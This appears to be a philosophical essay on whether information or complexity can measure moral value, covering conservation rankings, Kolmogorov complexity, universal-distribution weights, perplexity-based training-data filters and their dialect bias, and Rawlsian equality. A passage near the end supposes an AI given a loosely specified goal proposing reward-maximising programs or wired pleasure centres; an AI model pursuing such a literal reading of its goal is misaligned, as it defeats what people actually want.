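An updated version, EDGE2, also considers how endangered a species' relatives are. This is an improvement, because a close relative protects shared genes only if it survives. The Wildlife Society reports that researchers applied EDGE2 to 6,253 mammal species and identified 645 as priorities. The University of Cape Town's *Global Assessment Reveals Major Extinction Risk for Angiosperms* (2026) describes a study that scored 335,497 plant species and found that extinction threatens more than a fifth of the evolutionary history of flowering plants.

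Unlike Weitzman's approach, EDGE gives higher priority to species that are closer to extinction. In Weitzman's crane study, the whooping crane had a 35% chance of disappearing from the wild within 50 years, compared with 1% for the sandhill crane. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill's chance of survival would have added more than twice as much expected diversity as the same improvement in the whooping crane's, because the whooping crane had several close relatives.

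The United States government gives distinctiveness much less weight. Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, explain that since 1983 the Fish and Wildlife Service has ranked endangered species by how threatened they are, then by how likely they are to recover, using distinctiveness only to break ties. Spending also reflects what people want from the animals. Between 1993 and 2016, almost a third of the money for individual species went to Chinook salmon and steelhead, fish with great commercial and recreational value.

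### Chickens, villages and copied minds

A ranking of species becomes unfair if we use it to rank individual animals. Suppose a vet is treating a whooping crane and a pigeon, each with a broken wing. The crane's rarity is a good reason to make sure it can breed again, but rarity doesn't make the crane's wing hurt more. If the vet has one dose of painkiller and the pigeon is in more pain, the pigeon should get the dose.

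Farmed animals would be the most undervalued. If the 69 billion chickens that people eat each year lived identical lives, all of them after the first would together add only 36 bits. Their lives aren't identical, but factory farms keep them in much the same conditions, feed them the same food and kill them at about the same age. A company that standardised its farms further would make its chickens count for even less.

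Communities can also count for less as their members become more alike. Before a war, the people in a town may have a hundred different trades. In a refugee camp, they queue for the same rations and sleep in the same kind of tent. The records of their lives now overlap more, so the town would count for less after it had lost nearly everything. An official could raise its score by giving each family different rations, even if they all preferred the same ones.

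Digital minds would face the largest discount, because a company could copy them exactly. If a company ran 1,024 copies of a mind in pain and we measured their information together, the other 1,023 copies would add 10 bits to the first. Giving each copy its own random 1,000-bit serial number would raise this to about a million bits without changing how much any of them suffered.

Counting each copy separately would be fairer, but it may be hard to tell how many copies there are. Assuming that a suitable program would have experiences, Bostrom imagines splitting a computer in two by slicing every wire lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves. Once the insulation is in place, two computers run the same program and there are two experiences. If the insulation leaks or the components are unreliable, Bostrom argues that the number of experiences may lie between one and two, or even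 be a fraction such as 0.85. In that case the company could reduce the amount of pain by running fewer computers, but not by making the copies more alike.

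## Who chooses the code in which beings are measured

Before anyone can count the bits in a life, they have to choose a language to describe it in. A record that takes a billion bits in one programming language may take more or fewer in another. If value depends on the number of bits, the choice of language can affect which of two people counts for more.

### The invariance theorem

We always measure Kolmogorov complexity on some universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer if we give it the right instructions. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

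|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

Because U is universal, some program makes it simulate V. If we put that program in front of V's shortest program for *x*, U will print *x*. U's shortest program for *x* is therefore at most as long as those two programs combined. The same holds with the machines swapped.

The constant does not depend on *x*, so it hardly matters to mathematicians who study ever longer strings. If *c* is 400 bits, the machines' measurements may differ by 40% for a string of 1,000 bits, but by less than a billionth for a string of a trillion bits.

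The choice of language can matter a great deal when we compare two particular people. Suppose one language has a built-in command for milking a herd and another has one for giving a concert. Each command takes 10 bits in the language that has it and 400 bits in the other, where the programmer has to define it. A dairy farmer's record consists of the milking command and 1,000 other bits, and a touring musician's consists of the concert command and 1,200 other bits. The musician's record is longer in the first language, by 1,600 bits to 1,010, but the farmer's is longer in the second, by 1,400 to 1,210.

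| Language | Farmer | Musician | Longer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking built in | 1,010 bits | 1,600 bits | Musician's, by 590 |
| Concerts built in | 1,400 bits | 1,210 bits | Farmer's, by 190 |

The two records each change by only 390 bits, as the theorem allows, but in opposite directions. If longer descriptions mean more value, the musician is worth more in one language and the farmer in the other. A ranking is certain to hold in both languages only if the two records differ in length by more than twice the constant.

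The theorem also puts no limit on how large the constant can be. We could build a machine that prints the musician's whole record when its program is a single 0, and runs any ordinary program that follows a 1. This machine is universal, and on it the musician has a complexity of 1 bit.

We can't avoid the choice by rejecting this machine as rigged and asking for a simple or natural one, because measuring a machine's simplicity requires describing it in some language, and we would have to choose that language too. In 2010, the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this problem by letting universal machines imitate each other at random. He assumed that unnatural machines would be hard to imitate and so would come up rarely. But he proved that the process never settles into stable probabilities if it includes every universal machine, so we can't use it to choose one.

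### What compressors overlook

Even after choosing a machine, nobody can calculate everyone's score. Suppose a program 10,000 bits long could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. We could add a few instructions so that it goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The new program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

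We also can't find the shortest program by running all the short ones, because some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Logical depth has the same problem, since it depends on how long the shortest programs run.

Practical estimates therefore come from compressors such as gzip, which can't reduce the digits of π to the short program that generates them. Gzip can even miss exact repetition, because it only searches the previous 32 kilobytes or so. Suppose a farmer writes one kilobyte a day in a diary, and each year's entries repeat the last year's exactly, although no two days within a year are alike. Each repeated entry is then about 365 kilobytes after the original, too far for gzip to match them. After ten years, gzip would produce a file about ten times as long as one from a compressor that could search back a full year.

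Choosing a compressor is also a choice of code, and a riskier one than choosing a universal machine. The invariance theorem applies only to universal machines, so it doesn't guarantee that the output lengths of two compressors will differ by at most a constant.

### Weighing observers by how easily we can find them

A being's weight can also depend on how much information it takes to locate the being. This proposal uses the universal distribution, which Solomonoff introduced as a starting point for prediction. If you choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, the chance of getting a particular program of length L is 2^−L. The universal distribution gives each object the total chance of all the programs that print it, so an object with complexity K gets a probability of roughly 2^−K.

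Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed applying this to observers. According to the wiki page *UDASSA* (the proposal's acronym), the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011, after Dai had given it up. In the usual version, an observer's description has two parts, the laws of their world and their location in it. Among people in the same world, only the location differs, so someone we can locate with *b* bits gets a weight proportional to 2^−*b*. A longer description therefore gives a being less weight, although it would count in the being's favour if we valued complexity.

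One motive comes from cosmology. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Infinite Ethics* that the universe may well contain infinitely many happy and sad people. If we add up their welfare, helping one person can't change the total, so it seems not to matter what we do.

Weights can make the total finite. Suppose the people stand in an endless row and we number them with a standard code that uses 1 bit for the person at the front, 3 bits each for the next two, 5 bits each for the next four, and so on. The first person then gets a weight of ½, the next two get ⅛ each, the next four get 1/32 each, and so on, and the weights add up to exactly 1. If everyone has a welfare of 1, the total is also 1, and making the third person better off by 0.1 raises it by 0.0125.

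This doesn't work if welfare can grow without limit. If each person we locate with *b* bits had a welfare of 2^*b*, everyone would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite again. Defenders can reply that a single moment of experience can contain only a limited amount of pleasure or pain. That is plausible for human brains, but less obviously true of every possible mind.

The other motive concerns tiny chances of vast stakes. In the problem Yudkowsky called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people in another universe. He explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that 20 extra bits of complexity make a hypothesis about a million times less probable, but can increase the size of the universe it describes by a far larger factor. If we give the stranger's story a probability of 2^−100 and it involves 2^1,000 people, the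 expected number of deaths is 2^900, and we should apparently hand over the money.

Dai suggested weighting the victims by how simply we can locate them. However many there are, their weights add up to no more than 1, so the expected loss is at most 2^−100 of a fully weighted life. The solution is elegant, but it works by making almost all the victims count for almost nothing, even if the threat is real.

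### Who I might be and who matters

The universal distribution can tell us what to believe or whom to care about, and these uses need different defences.

The proposal can also be used to assign probabilities, such as how likely you are to have woken up in each of several identical rooms. If one room takes fewer bits to locate, you should expect to be in that one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined the proposal in 2021, objects that anyone in another room would then be confidently wrong. A defender can answer that if there are infinitely many rooms, we have to favour some of them, because equal probabilities wouldn't add up to 1.

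Evidence can also correct a bad choice of machine when we use the distribution for prediction. Someone who starts with a strange machine will forecast badly at first, but will eventually improve as observations rule out the programs that predicted something else, though this may take far longer than a human lifetime. Moral weights don't predict observations, so no observation will show a person that they should have used another machine to weigh their neighbours.

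Dai's own thought experiment separates the two uses. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, he imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded him into a computer and offers to support his family if he correctly guesses whether a ten-sided die will land on 0. If it lands on 0, the scientist will make 90 extra copies of him before he answers. All the copies will give the same answer.

Across the ten possible rolls, there are 91 copies if the die lands on 0 and 9 in the other nine cases combined. If each copy counts equally, a copy might therefore be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. But Dai would still guess that it didn't, since that guess supports his family in nine cases out of ten, and his decision depends on what happens to them rather than on how many copies of him there are.

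Bostrom made a related point in reply to Dai's solution to the mugging. If a small universe contains two very similar observers, each might give a probability of ½ to being either one, but each should have a moral weight of 1. The probabilities have to add up to 1 because you are only one of the observers, but the moral weights don't because both observers exist.

### An hour against 120 years

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally happy, and we can locate Ana with 10 bits and Ben with 30. Ana's weight is 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, and Ben's is 2^−30, or about one in a billion. Ana therefore counts for 2^20 times as much, or about a million. Sparing her an hour of pain would be worth as much as sparing Ben the same pain for about 120 years.

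Ana might be easier to find only because she lives next to the planet's tallest mountain. If somebody built an even taller tower beside Ben's house, his weight could rise a thousandfold without changing how he felt. By these weights, a government might do more good by building the tower than by treating his illness.

The choice of machine also affects weights much more than it affects lengths. Under the invariance theorem, the lengths measured on two machines differ by at most a constant number of bits, but each bit of difference halves or doubles a weight. A difference of 400 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^400, a number with 121 digits.

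Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World* defines impartiality as weighting equally every place where there is value, such as each person's life, wherever it is in space and time. Ana and Ben's weights violate this even though their world is finite and ordinary addition would have worked.

The theory also gives strange results for infinite worlds. In the endless row, the person at the front has half of the total weight. If that person has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has −0.9, the weighted total is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. The theory therefore ranks creating this world above creating nothing, although the world contains one happy person and infinitely many miserable ones.

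### What defenders say

A defender can point out that we don't know the shortest way to locate anyone. The mountain is only a guess, and the shortest program may use something we have never thought of. If we have no reason to think that Ana is easier to find than Ben, we should treat them equally. Carlsmith, although critical of the proposal, suggests that people would have to use it this way in practice.

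That would prevent most of the harm, but Ana and Ben would then be equal only because we are ignorant. A doctor who discovered Ben's extra 20 bits would have a reason to stop treating him.

Each extra bit halves a person's weight. The differences between people might still be small, because 33 bits are enough to give each of eight billion people a number, and numbers of the same length give everyone the same weight. But defenders can't make the weights equal everywhere, because unequal weights keep the total finite in an infinite world and limit the stakes in the mugging. The more equal they make the weights, the less the proposal helps with the problems that motivated it.

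Another defence is that counting people is less basic than it seems. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands tails. We can arrange for someone to suffer if this takes more than 100 tosses, or if it takes fewer than 100. The first arrangement leads to suffering in infinitely many outcomes and the second in only 99, but the first is clearly better because the second makes suffering almost certain. Defenders conclude that we should measure suffering by its total weight rather than by counting cases.

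The analogy seems to fail for people who all exist. Only one number of tosses will actually happen, so an unlikely outcome will probably harm nobody. But Ben's pain is happening, even though locating him takes 30 bits.

Christiano's best argument concerns cases like Bostrom's sliced computer, where anyone who counts minds has to say when one becomes two. According to Christiano, the universal distribution avoids that question. If the computer is two atoms thick, there are already two equally short descriptions of the mind's location, one for each layer, and splitting the layers doesn't change the total weight of those descriptions.

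This appeals to anyone who doubts that there is always a whole number of minds. But it implies that a mind on the thicker computer counts twice as much as one on the thinner computer, though neither mind could notice the difference. It also assumes that the shortest description picks out layers of atoms. The result could be different if the description picked out computers or patterns of cause and effect.

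Hal Finney, a computer scientist who found the proposal attractive, notes in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) that the distribution gives a probability of zero to devices that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. If we used it for moral weight, someone living in a universe that no program could describe would count for nothing, however much pain they were in.

### Text that a model finds surprising

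AI developers face a practical version of this problem when they choose text for training language models. They can't read the whole web, so some of them use a small language model to score each page by its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per word).

Real systems use tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A page with an average surprisal of 5 bits per word has a perplexity of 32, so on average each word was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely words.

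Suppose the model was trained on Wikipedia and scores two sentences with the same meaning. "She has been married for a long time" has eight words, and the model assigns each one 5 bits of surprisal, which gives a perplexity of 32. A speaker of African American English can say "She been married", with the stress on "been". The model assigns each of these three words 8 bits, which gives a perplexity of 256. A filter that discards text with a perplexity above 100 would keep the longer sentence and discard the shorter one, even though the shorter one takes only 24 bits in total and the longer one takes 40.

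In 2020, Guillaume Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook used models trained on Wikipedia to sort web pages in many languages into three groups by perplexity. They noticed that the least predictable group contained good text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums, so they didn't delete it. Other developers have used perplexity scores to decide which text to discard.

In 2024, Zachary Ankner and colleagues found that a small model's perplexity scores could be used to select training text that improved a much larger model's performance. But the best text to keep was the least predictable in one collection and the moderately predictable in another, so even engineers who care only about performance can't equate low perplexity with high quality.

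Some filters use a classifier trained to recognise text that resembles a chosen set of examples. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, which favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and links popular on Reddit. When they applied it to articles from American high school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores for other texts did not correspond to their factual accuracy or to whether they had won literary awards.

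In 2025, Nicholas Deas and colleagues examined 12 mostly English collections of training text. African American Language made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any of them. The team also tested automated filters of several kinds, and most were more likely to keep texts in White mainstream English.

A filter is a proxy for the usefulness of a text, so discarding a man's writing doesn't imply that he matters less. Developers can fix the filter when it fails, but its mistakes still affect people, since a model trained on little of someone's dialect will probably interpret what they say less accurately.

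Some people pay more to use a language model because of how it encodes their language. In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies often charge by the token, so the same question may cost up to 15 times as much to ask in one language as in another. In 2025, Jessica Lundin and colleagues tested ten language models on questions in 16 African languages and found that the models were less accurate where words took more tokens.

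The invariance theorem does not help these speakers. A universal machine needs only one fixed-length program to handle a new language, however many sentences follow, whereas these speakers need extra tokens for every sentence.

Predictable writing can also count against the writer. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven programs for detecting AI-written text, many of which treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, partly because the essays used common words in common combinations. People could therefore be accused of cheating because their writing is too predictable, as well as excluded from a training set because it is too surprising.

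Developers can choose fairer codes. In 2025, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues released a text collection covering more than a thousand languages, with filtering thresholds adapted to each language instead of copied from English. The same approach could help with dialects, but somebody would have to decide which dialects deserve their own thresholds, which can't be determined from perplexity.

### Whether it is honest to depend on the observer

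A defender of informational value might call all of this a merit, because everyone describes the world from some point of view and it is more honest to state a theory's code openly than to pretend it has none. Schmidhuber claimed only that a face was beautiful to a particular observer, not that it was beautiful in itself.

Dai (2007) comes to a similar view about weights in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*. He points out that there are infinitely many universal Turing machines (UTMs), the standard mathematical model of a universal computer, and asks, "Why that UTM and not some other?" He concludes that we don't need an objective measure. The weights can represent how much someone cares about each outcome, and different people may care about different things.

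This is a good account of interest and taste. If a student finds a proof fascinating and the teacher doesn't, neither is making a mistake. It may even be right about morality, since some philosophers think that all moral judgements ultimately express what people care about. On that view, giving everyone equal weight is also a choice.

But if weights only express what someone cares about, the universal distribution loses most of its authority. Caring equally about Ana and Ben is not a mathematical error. Someone who cares a million times more about Ana can't defend this by citing a formula, because they chose the machine and chose to let the length of a program affect how much they care.

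Disclosing a bias also doesn't make it fair. A judge who admits to favouring people from their home town is more honest than one who hides it, but still shouldn't hear a case between someone from that town and an outsider.

A different code can put the farmer above the musician, or Ben above Ana, without changing anything about how their lives go for them. Changing a unit doesn't alter rankings in this way. If we measure two people's heights in feet instead of metres, the numbers change, but the same person is still taller.

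## Whether welfare and equal standing can be added to the measures

Even if everyone agreed on a code, informational measures would still have two gaps. An amount of information can be zero but never negative, so it doesn't show whether a life is good or bad for the person living it. Some people also score higher than others, so anyone who treats the scores as measures of worth gives people unequal standing.

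Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes a wonderful life from a terrible one, because it has no sign to separate pleasure from pain. Suppose we replace every pleasure in a complete record of someone's life with an equally strong pain, and every pain with an equally strong pleasure, and that the instruction for this swap takes 1,000 bits. Adding the instruction to the shortest program for the original record gives a program for the swapped one. The same instruction also reverses the swap, so the two records differ in complexity by at most 1,000 bits. If a wonderful life takes a billion bits to describe, its terrible counterpart has the same complexity to within one part in a million.

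Defenders could try to correct the undervaluation by adding welfare or equal standing to the measure. But if the addition alone determines how much value something has, there is no reason to keep information in the measure.

### Multiplying information by usefulness

On the forum LessWrong, yun dong (2025), in *Information and Ethical Value*, defines the value of an entity X to a system S as

IV(X→S) = I(X|S) × e(X→S).

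I(X|S) is the unique information in X, meaning the information that S does not already contain. The factor e runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well that information serves the goals of S. In this framework, unique information is necessary but not sufficient for value, which is a more cautious claim than equating the two.

yun dong estimates that the structure of a brain holds between 10 gigabytes and 1 terabyte. Suppose a nurse has 100 gigabytes of unique information and a con artist has 300.

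| Nurse's factor | Con artist's factor | Nurse's value | Con artist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 30 |

Whoever sets the factors can rank either person first. The nurse ranks higher if her factor is more than three times the con artist's, but the framework gives no procedure for measuring either factor. If everyone has the same factor, people are still ranked by information alone, so adding the factor doesn't fix the original problem.

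The factor also can't make value negative, because it can't go below zero. yun dong compares it to the cosine of the angle between the information and the system's goal. Cosines can be negative, so we could easily extend the range down to −1. Agony could then have negative value, but the minus sign would come entirely from the factor.

The amount of information would still limit how bad anything could be. yun dong puts the brain's momentary state at less than 10 megabytes, and considers momentary consciousness far less important than memory and personality. Multiplied by a factor of −1, a state of agony would be worth −10 megabytes at worst. Losing a thousandth of a 10-gigabyte memory would be just as bad, but most people in agony would willingly lose their memories of a few old holidays to make it stop.

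We could try to choose factors that correct for this. Suppose a newborn with 10 gigabytes and an adult with 100 are in equal pain. If both have a factor of −0.5, the newborn's pain is worth −5 and the adult's −50. To make the pains count equally, we have to give the newborn a factor ten times as large. In general, we have to divide each factor by the amount of information, which then cancels out, so the result depends only on the pain.

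It also matters whose goals we use. If S is a society, a hermit who does nothing for it has no value. If S is the hermit, I(X|S) is zero because X contains no information that S lacks, so by this formula a person's life can have value only to others.

### Pleasure as symmetry

In 2016, Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, proposed the symmetry theory of valence, a theory of how the structure of an experience makes it pleasant or painful. He assumes that every experience corresponds to a mathematical object that shares its structure, and claims that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. Nobody can observe the object directly, so researchers look for signs of it in brain activity, bodily rhythms and people's descriptions of their experiences.

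Music gives the clearest example. A piano note at 220 hertz also contains fainter tones at 440, 660, 880 hertz and so on. The note an octave higher has tones at 440, 880 and so on, all of which are also in the lower note. The note a semitone higher has its lowest tone at about 233 hertz, which clashes with the 220-hertz tone and produces about 13 beats a second. Most people find the octave smooth and the semitone rough. *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2020) describes the beats as breaking the symmetry of the sound wave, and adds that the octave is easier to compress.

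As further evidence, he contrasts a massage, which he describes as a harmonious pattern across the body, with bodily pain, which seems to break that pattern up. He also cites a 2019 study of people in the jhanas, states of deep concentration that Buddhist meditators describe as blissful. The participants' brain activity had a clear rhythm at 5.6 hertz and another at almost exactly twice that rate.

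Much of this evidence comes from introspection, or concerns the symmetry of a sound rather than of the experience it causes. The Qualia Research Institute's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* acknowledges that people applying the theory usually assume the symmetry carries over from the sound to the experience. The theory also needs extra explanations for some apparent counterexamples. For instance, people tire of looking at a beautiful cathedral, and Gómez-Emilsson suggests this is because the brain adds dissonance once it has stopped learning.

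He proposed testing whether very pleasant states have brain rhythms in harmony with each other. In his view, a positive result would validate the theory, but a negative one "doesn't invalidate it", because the symmetry could appear in other ways. Since the theory cannot fail this test, a positive result would support it only weakly.

The theory ranks states of mind in an unusual order:

| State | Information in the experience | How it feels |
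|---|---|---|
| Deepest meditation, or the best experiences on the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT | Close to zero | Extremely good |
| Something like white noise | High | About neutral |
| The worst experiences on 5-MeO-DMT | Low, because the pattern is regular apart from a few flaws | Extremely bad |

A monk in deep meditation could be having one of the best experiences possible, even though the monk's life has little novelty and their brain activity may be easy to compress. Steady contentment can also score well, which it cannot if we feel good only while prediction error is falling.

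If the theory is true, the missing sign comes from whether the pattern has flaws, not from the amount of information, since ecstasy and agony both contain little information. At most, the amount of information indicates how far from neutral a state could be. Someone who accepted the theory would do better to measure symmetry directly, and could then be an ordinary hedonist with an unusual account of pleasure.

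### Equality above a threshold

A sign would not give people equal standing. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains how people can be equals even though all their abilities vary. In a circle with a radius of 1, points 0.1 and 0.9 from the centre are both inside, and neither is more inside than the other. Rawls calls being inside the circle a range property.

For people, Rawls chooses the property of moral personality, which is the capacity to form a plan for one's own life and the capacity for a sense of justice. Anyone who has both capacities to a minimum degree has a claim to equal basic rights. An outstanding judge may have a much better sense of justice than a neighbour, but doesn't get a stronger right to free speech. Babies qualify too, because Rawls requires only the potential for these capacities.

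Someone could propose a minimum amount of information in the same way, but Rawls explains why this would fit badly with maximising information. Wanting as much of something as possible gives us a reason to look for differences between people that affect the total, and these may seem to justify "different grades of citizenship". Rawls's theory of justice can ignore such differences because it doesn't maximise anything, but a person who thinks more information is always better would have to give up that view, at least about people's standing, to do the same.

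Many philosophers share Richard Arneson's doubt about thresholds, so they think Rawls can't ignore differences above the threshold he sets for moral personality. Other critics complain that Rawls gives no independent reason for choosing moral personality. Andersson (2022), in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, replies that Rawls was asking only about fair terms for people who cooperate. On this reading, the ability to take part in cooperation explains the threshold, and differences above it depend on luck that people did nothing to deserve.

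This is a reasonable defence of Rawls, but it doesn't justify a threshold based on information. It is hard to think of any cooperation that requires a mind of at least 10 gigabytes, rather than one that can understand and keep an agreement.

### People below the threshold

Rawls admits that people who permanently lack moral personality "may present a difficulty", but doesn't examine it. Other philosophers have argued about it for decades, often because they wanted to change how we treat animals. Researchers carry out painful and often lethal experiments on other primates, but nobody is allowed to do this to a human who is equally unable to consent.

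Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) reports on a conference where Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer defended cognitive capacity as a measure of moral status. McMahan's example was that killing a human is more serious than killing a squirrel. If we don't believe in souls, cognitive capacity is an obvious explanation for that difference. But some people with profound cognitive disabilities have no greater capacity than many animals. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer therefore proposes that we give up the idea that all human lives have equal value and adopt a graduated view that covers both humans and animals.

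Eva Kittay, a philosopher who raised a daughter with a severe cognitive disability, rejects this way of deciding who counts. She thinks a person's relationships matter as well as their individual capacities. She also doubts that we should assume any human entirely lacks the relevant capacities. McMahan answers that the brain develops gradually and can stop developing at any stage, so some people very probably do lack them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out that even if he is right, this is extremely difficult to establish about any particular person, because tests can miss the abilities of people who don't speak.

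Comparing disabled people to animals is also dangerous in itself. The philosopher Alice Crary has described how people in Europe and the English-speaking world made this comparison when they urged others to abuse or kill disabled people. This history is a good reason for care, though it doesn't show which account of moral status is correct. Kittay's emphasis on relationships also has a problem, because a baby whom nobody loves needs at least as much protection as one with devoted parents.

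An informational ranking would be harsher than Singer's view in one respect. Singer's graduated view concerns the value of lives, and he has long held that equal pains matter equally, whoever feels them, so he could treat a disabled girl's toothache as just as bad as a professor's. If her information determined how much she counted, her toothache would matter less than the professor's.

An information threshold that protected her would be hard to set. On yun dong's estimates, it could be no higher than 10 gigabytes to include every human brain, but a large disk full of random digits would then easily qualify. An empowerment threshold would have to be zero to include a fully conscious man who can't move, and a stone would then qualify too.

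The cutoff on the perturbational complexity index is more promising, but researchers validated it against people's reports of being conscious. If everyone above the cutoff counts equally, the range property is really consciousness, and the index is a fallible test for it.

### Caps, rights and separate values

Instead of a threshold, we could count each person's information only up to a cap. With a cap of 50 gigabytes, people with 60 and 100 gigabytes count equally, but someone with 20 counts for less than half as much. With a cap of 10, all three are equal, but only because we chose a level they all reach. A cap also hides losses. If a stroke destroyed half of someone's 100 gigabytes, their score under the 50-gigabyte cap would not change.

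Another option is to guarantee equal rights first, and maximise information only within the limits they set. This would protect the average patient from losing out to the genius whom Vidal and Delahaye's theory seems to value more, as long as the rights don't depend on their usefulness to society. Information could still be used to choose between options that respect everyone's rights. For example, a city might have money left for either a laboratory or a park, and the laboratory would probably score higher.

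Equal rights don't distinguish good experiences from bad ones. Everyone in the city could be lonely and miserable even if nobody had violated their rights, and a planner who wanted only more information would have no reason to help them. Rules that prioritize the people with the least power have a similar limitation, since someone can have plenty of choices and still be in pain.

We could also treat complexity as one value among several:

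total value = welfare + *w* × complexity,

where *w* is the weight we give to complexity. Take the dog in pain and the archive that nobody will read. Suppose relieving the dog is worth 100 units of welfare and the archive has 10,000 units of complexity. We should help the dog if *w* is below 0.01. If *w* is 0.001, the archive is worth 10, so the dog wins easily, but 11 such archives would be worth 110 and outweigh it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can use complexity only to break ties.

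This seems the best of the three options. It explains why we might regret the loss of a language or a rainforest even if nobody were worse off, and it doesn't make anyone's pain count for less. But we should use information only to help decide what to preserve, and leave out the complexity of the people themselves. Otherwise, when two patients would benefit equally from a drug, the more complex one would always get it.

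### Whether our values have a short description

If complexity is only one value among several, the full list may be long. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Complexity of value*, argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short rule could specify a good goal for an AI. Even a single value may need a long description. If we asked an AI for worthwhile happiness, it might propose filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. If we ruled that out, it might propose a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. We would have to explain that we want real friends, and then what makes a friendship good. The word "welfare" in the formula above may therefore leave out most of what we would need to specify.

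The thesis is about the length of the description of what we care about, so it doesn't imply that complex things are valuable. A long list of values could still favour a quiet life in one village.

Yudkowsky thinks we should expect short rules to fail to capture our values because hardly any strings are compressible. But this counting argument assumes that our values resemble a typical string rather than one like the digits of π, which a short program can generate. Our values may also become simpler when we reflect on them, since someone who gets bored easily might wish they didn't and see no reason to preserve boredom forever.

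The examples are more convincing than the counting. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a shorter entry with the same title, compares leaving out one value to getting one digit of a phone number wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has all our values except that it doesn't care about conscious experience. It might keep making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. That future could be a complete success by a measure of knowledge or compression progress.

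A defender of informational value can reply that a standard is useful precisely when it conflicts with our judgments. Many people were once certain that slaves and foreigners hardly mattered, and a simple rule can expose such prejudices because it allows no convenient exceptions. We also have reason to distrust our intuitions, since evolution favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that arguments of this kind imply that we should drastically revise human values.

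This reply gives us a reason to question our intuitions, but not to prefer information to welfare. Our admiration for complex things also evolved, and Vidal and Delahaye supported logical depth by showing that it fits many values people already hold. The rule that equal pains count equally is just as simple, and it corrects our prejudices against foreigners and animals more directly. Evolution may also explain why we think pain is bad, but someone with a burned hand seems to have better evidence for that belief than anyone has for the intrinsic value of logical depth.

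Yudkowsky answers the charge of parochialism differently. He would welcome a future full of strange beings whose pleasures we couldn't understand, but he argues that even this hope is a human value, which an AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips would not share. We can agree that our standards have to come from us without knowing how long a description of them would be.

One reader, commenting on GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value*, doubted that the exact length makes much practical difference. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only to maximise the amount of diamond, we would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a precise definition of that goal. The only exception the reader could think of was the view that we should maximise complexity. But supporters of that view aren't ready to commit either, because they would have to choose a machine for measuring complexity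 and a rule for combining the scores, and either choice can reverse a ranking.
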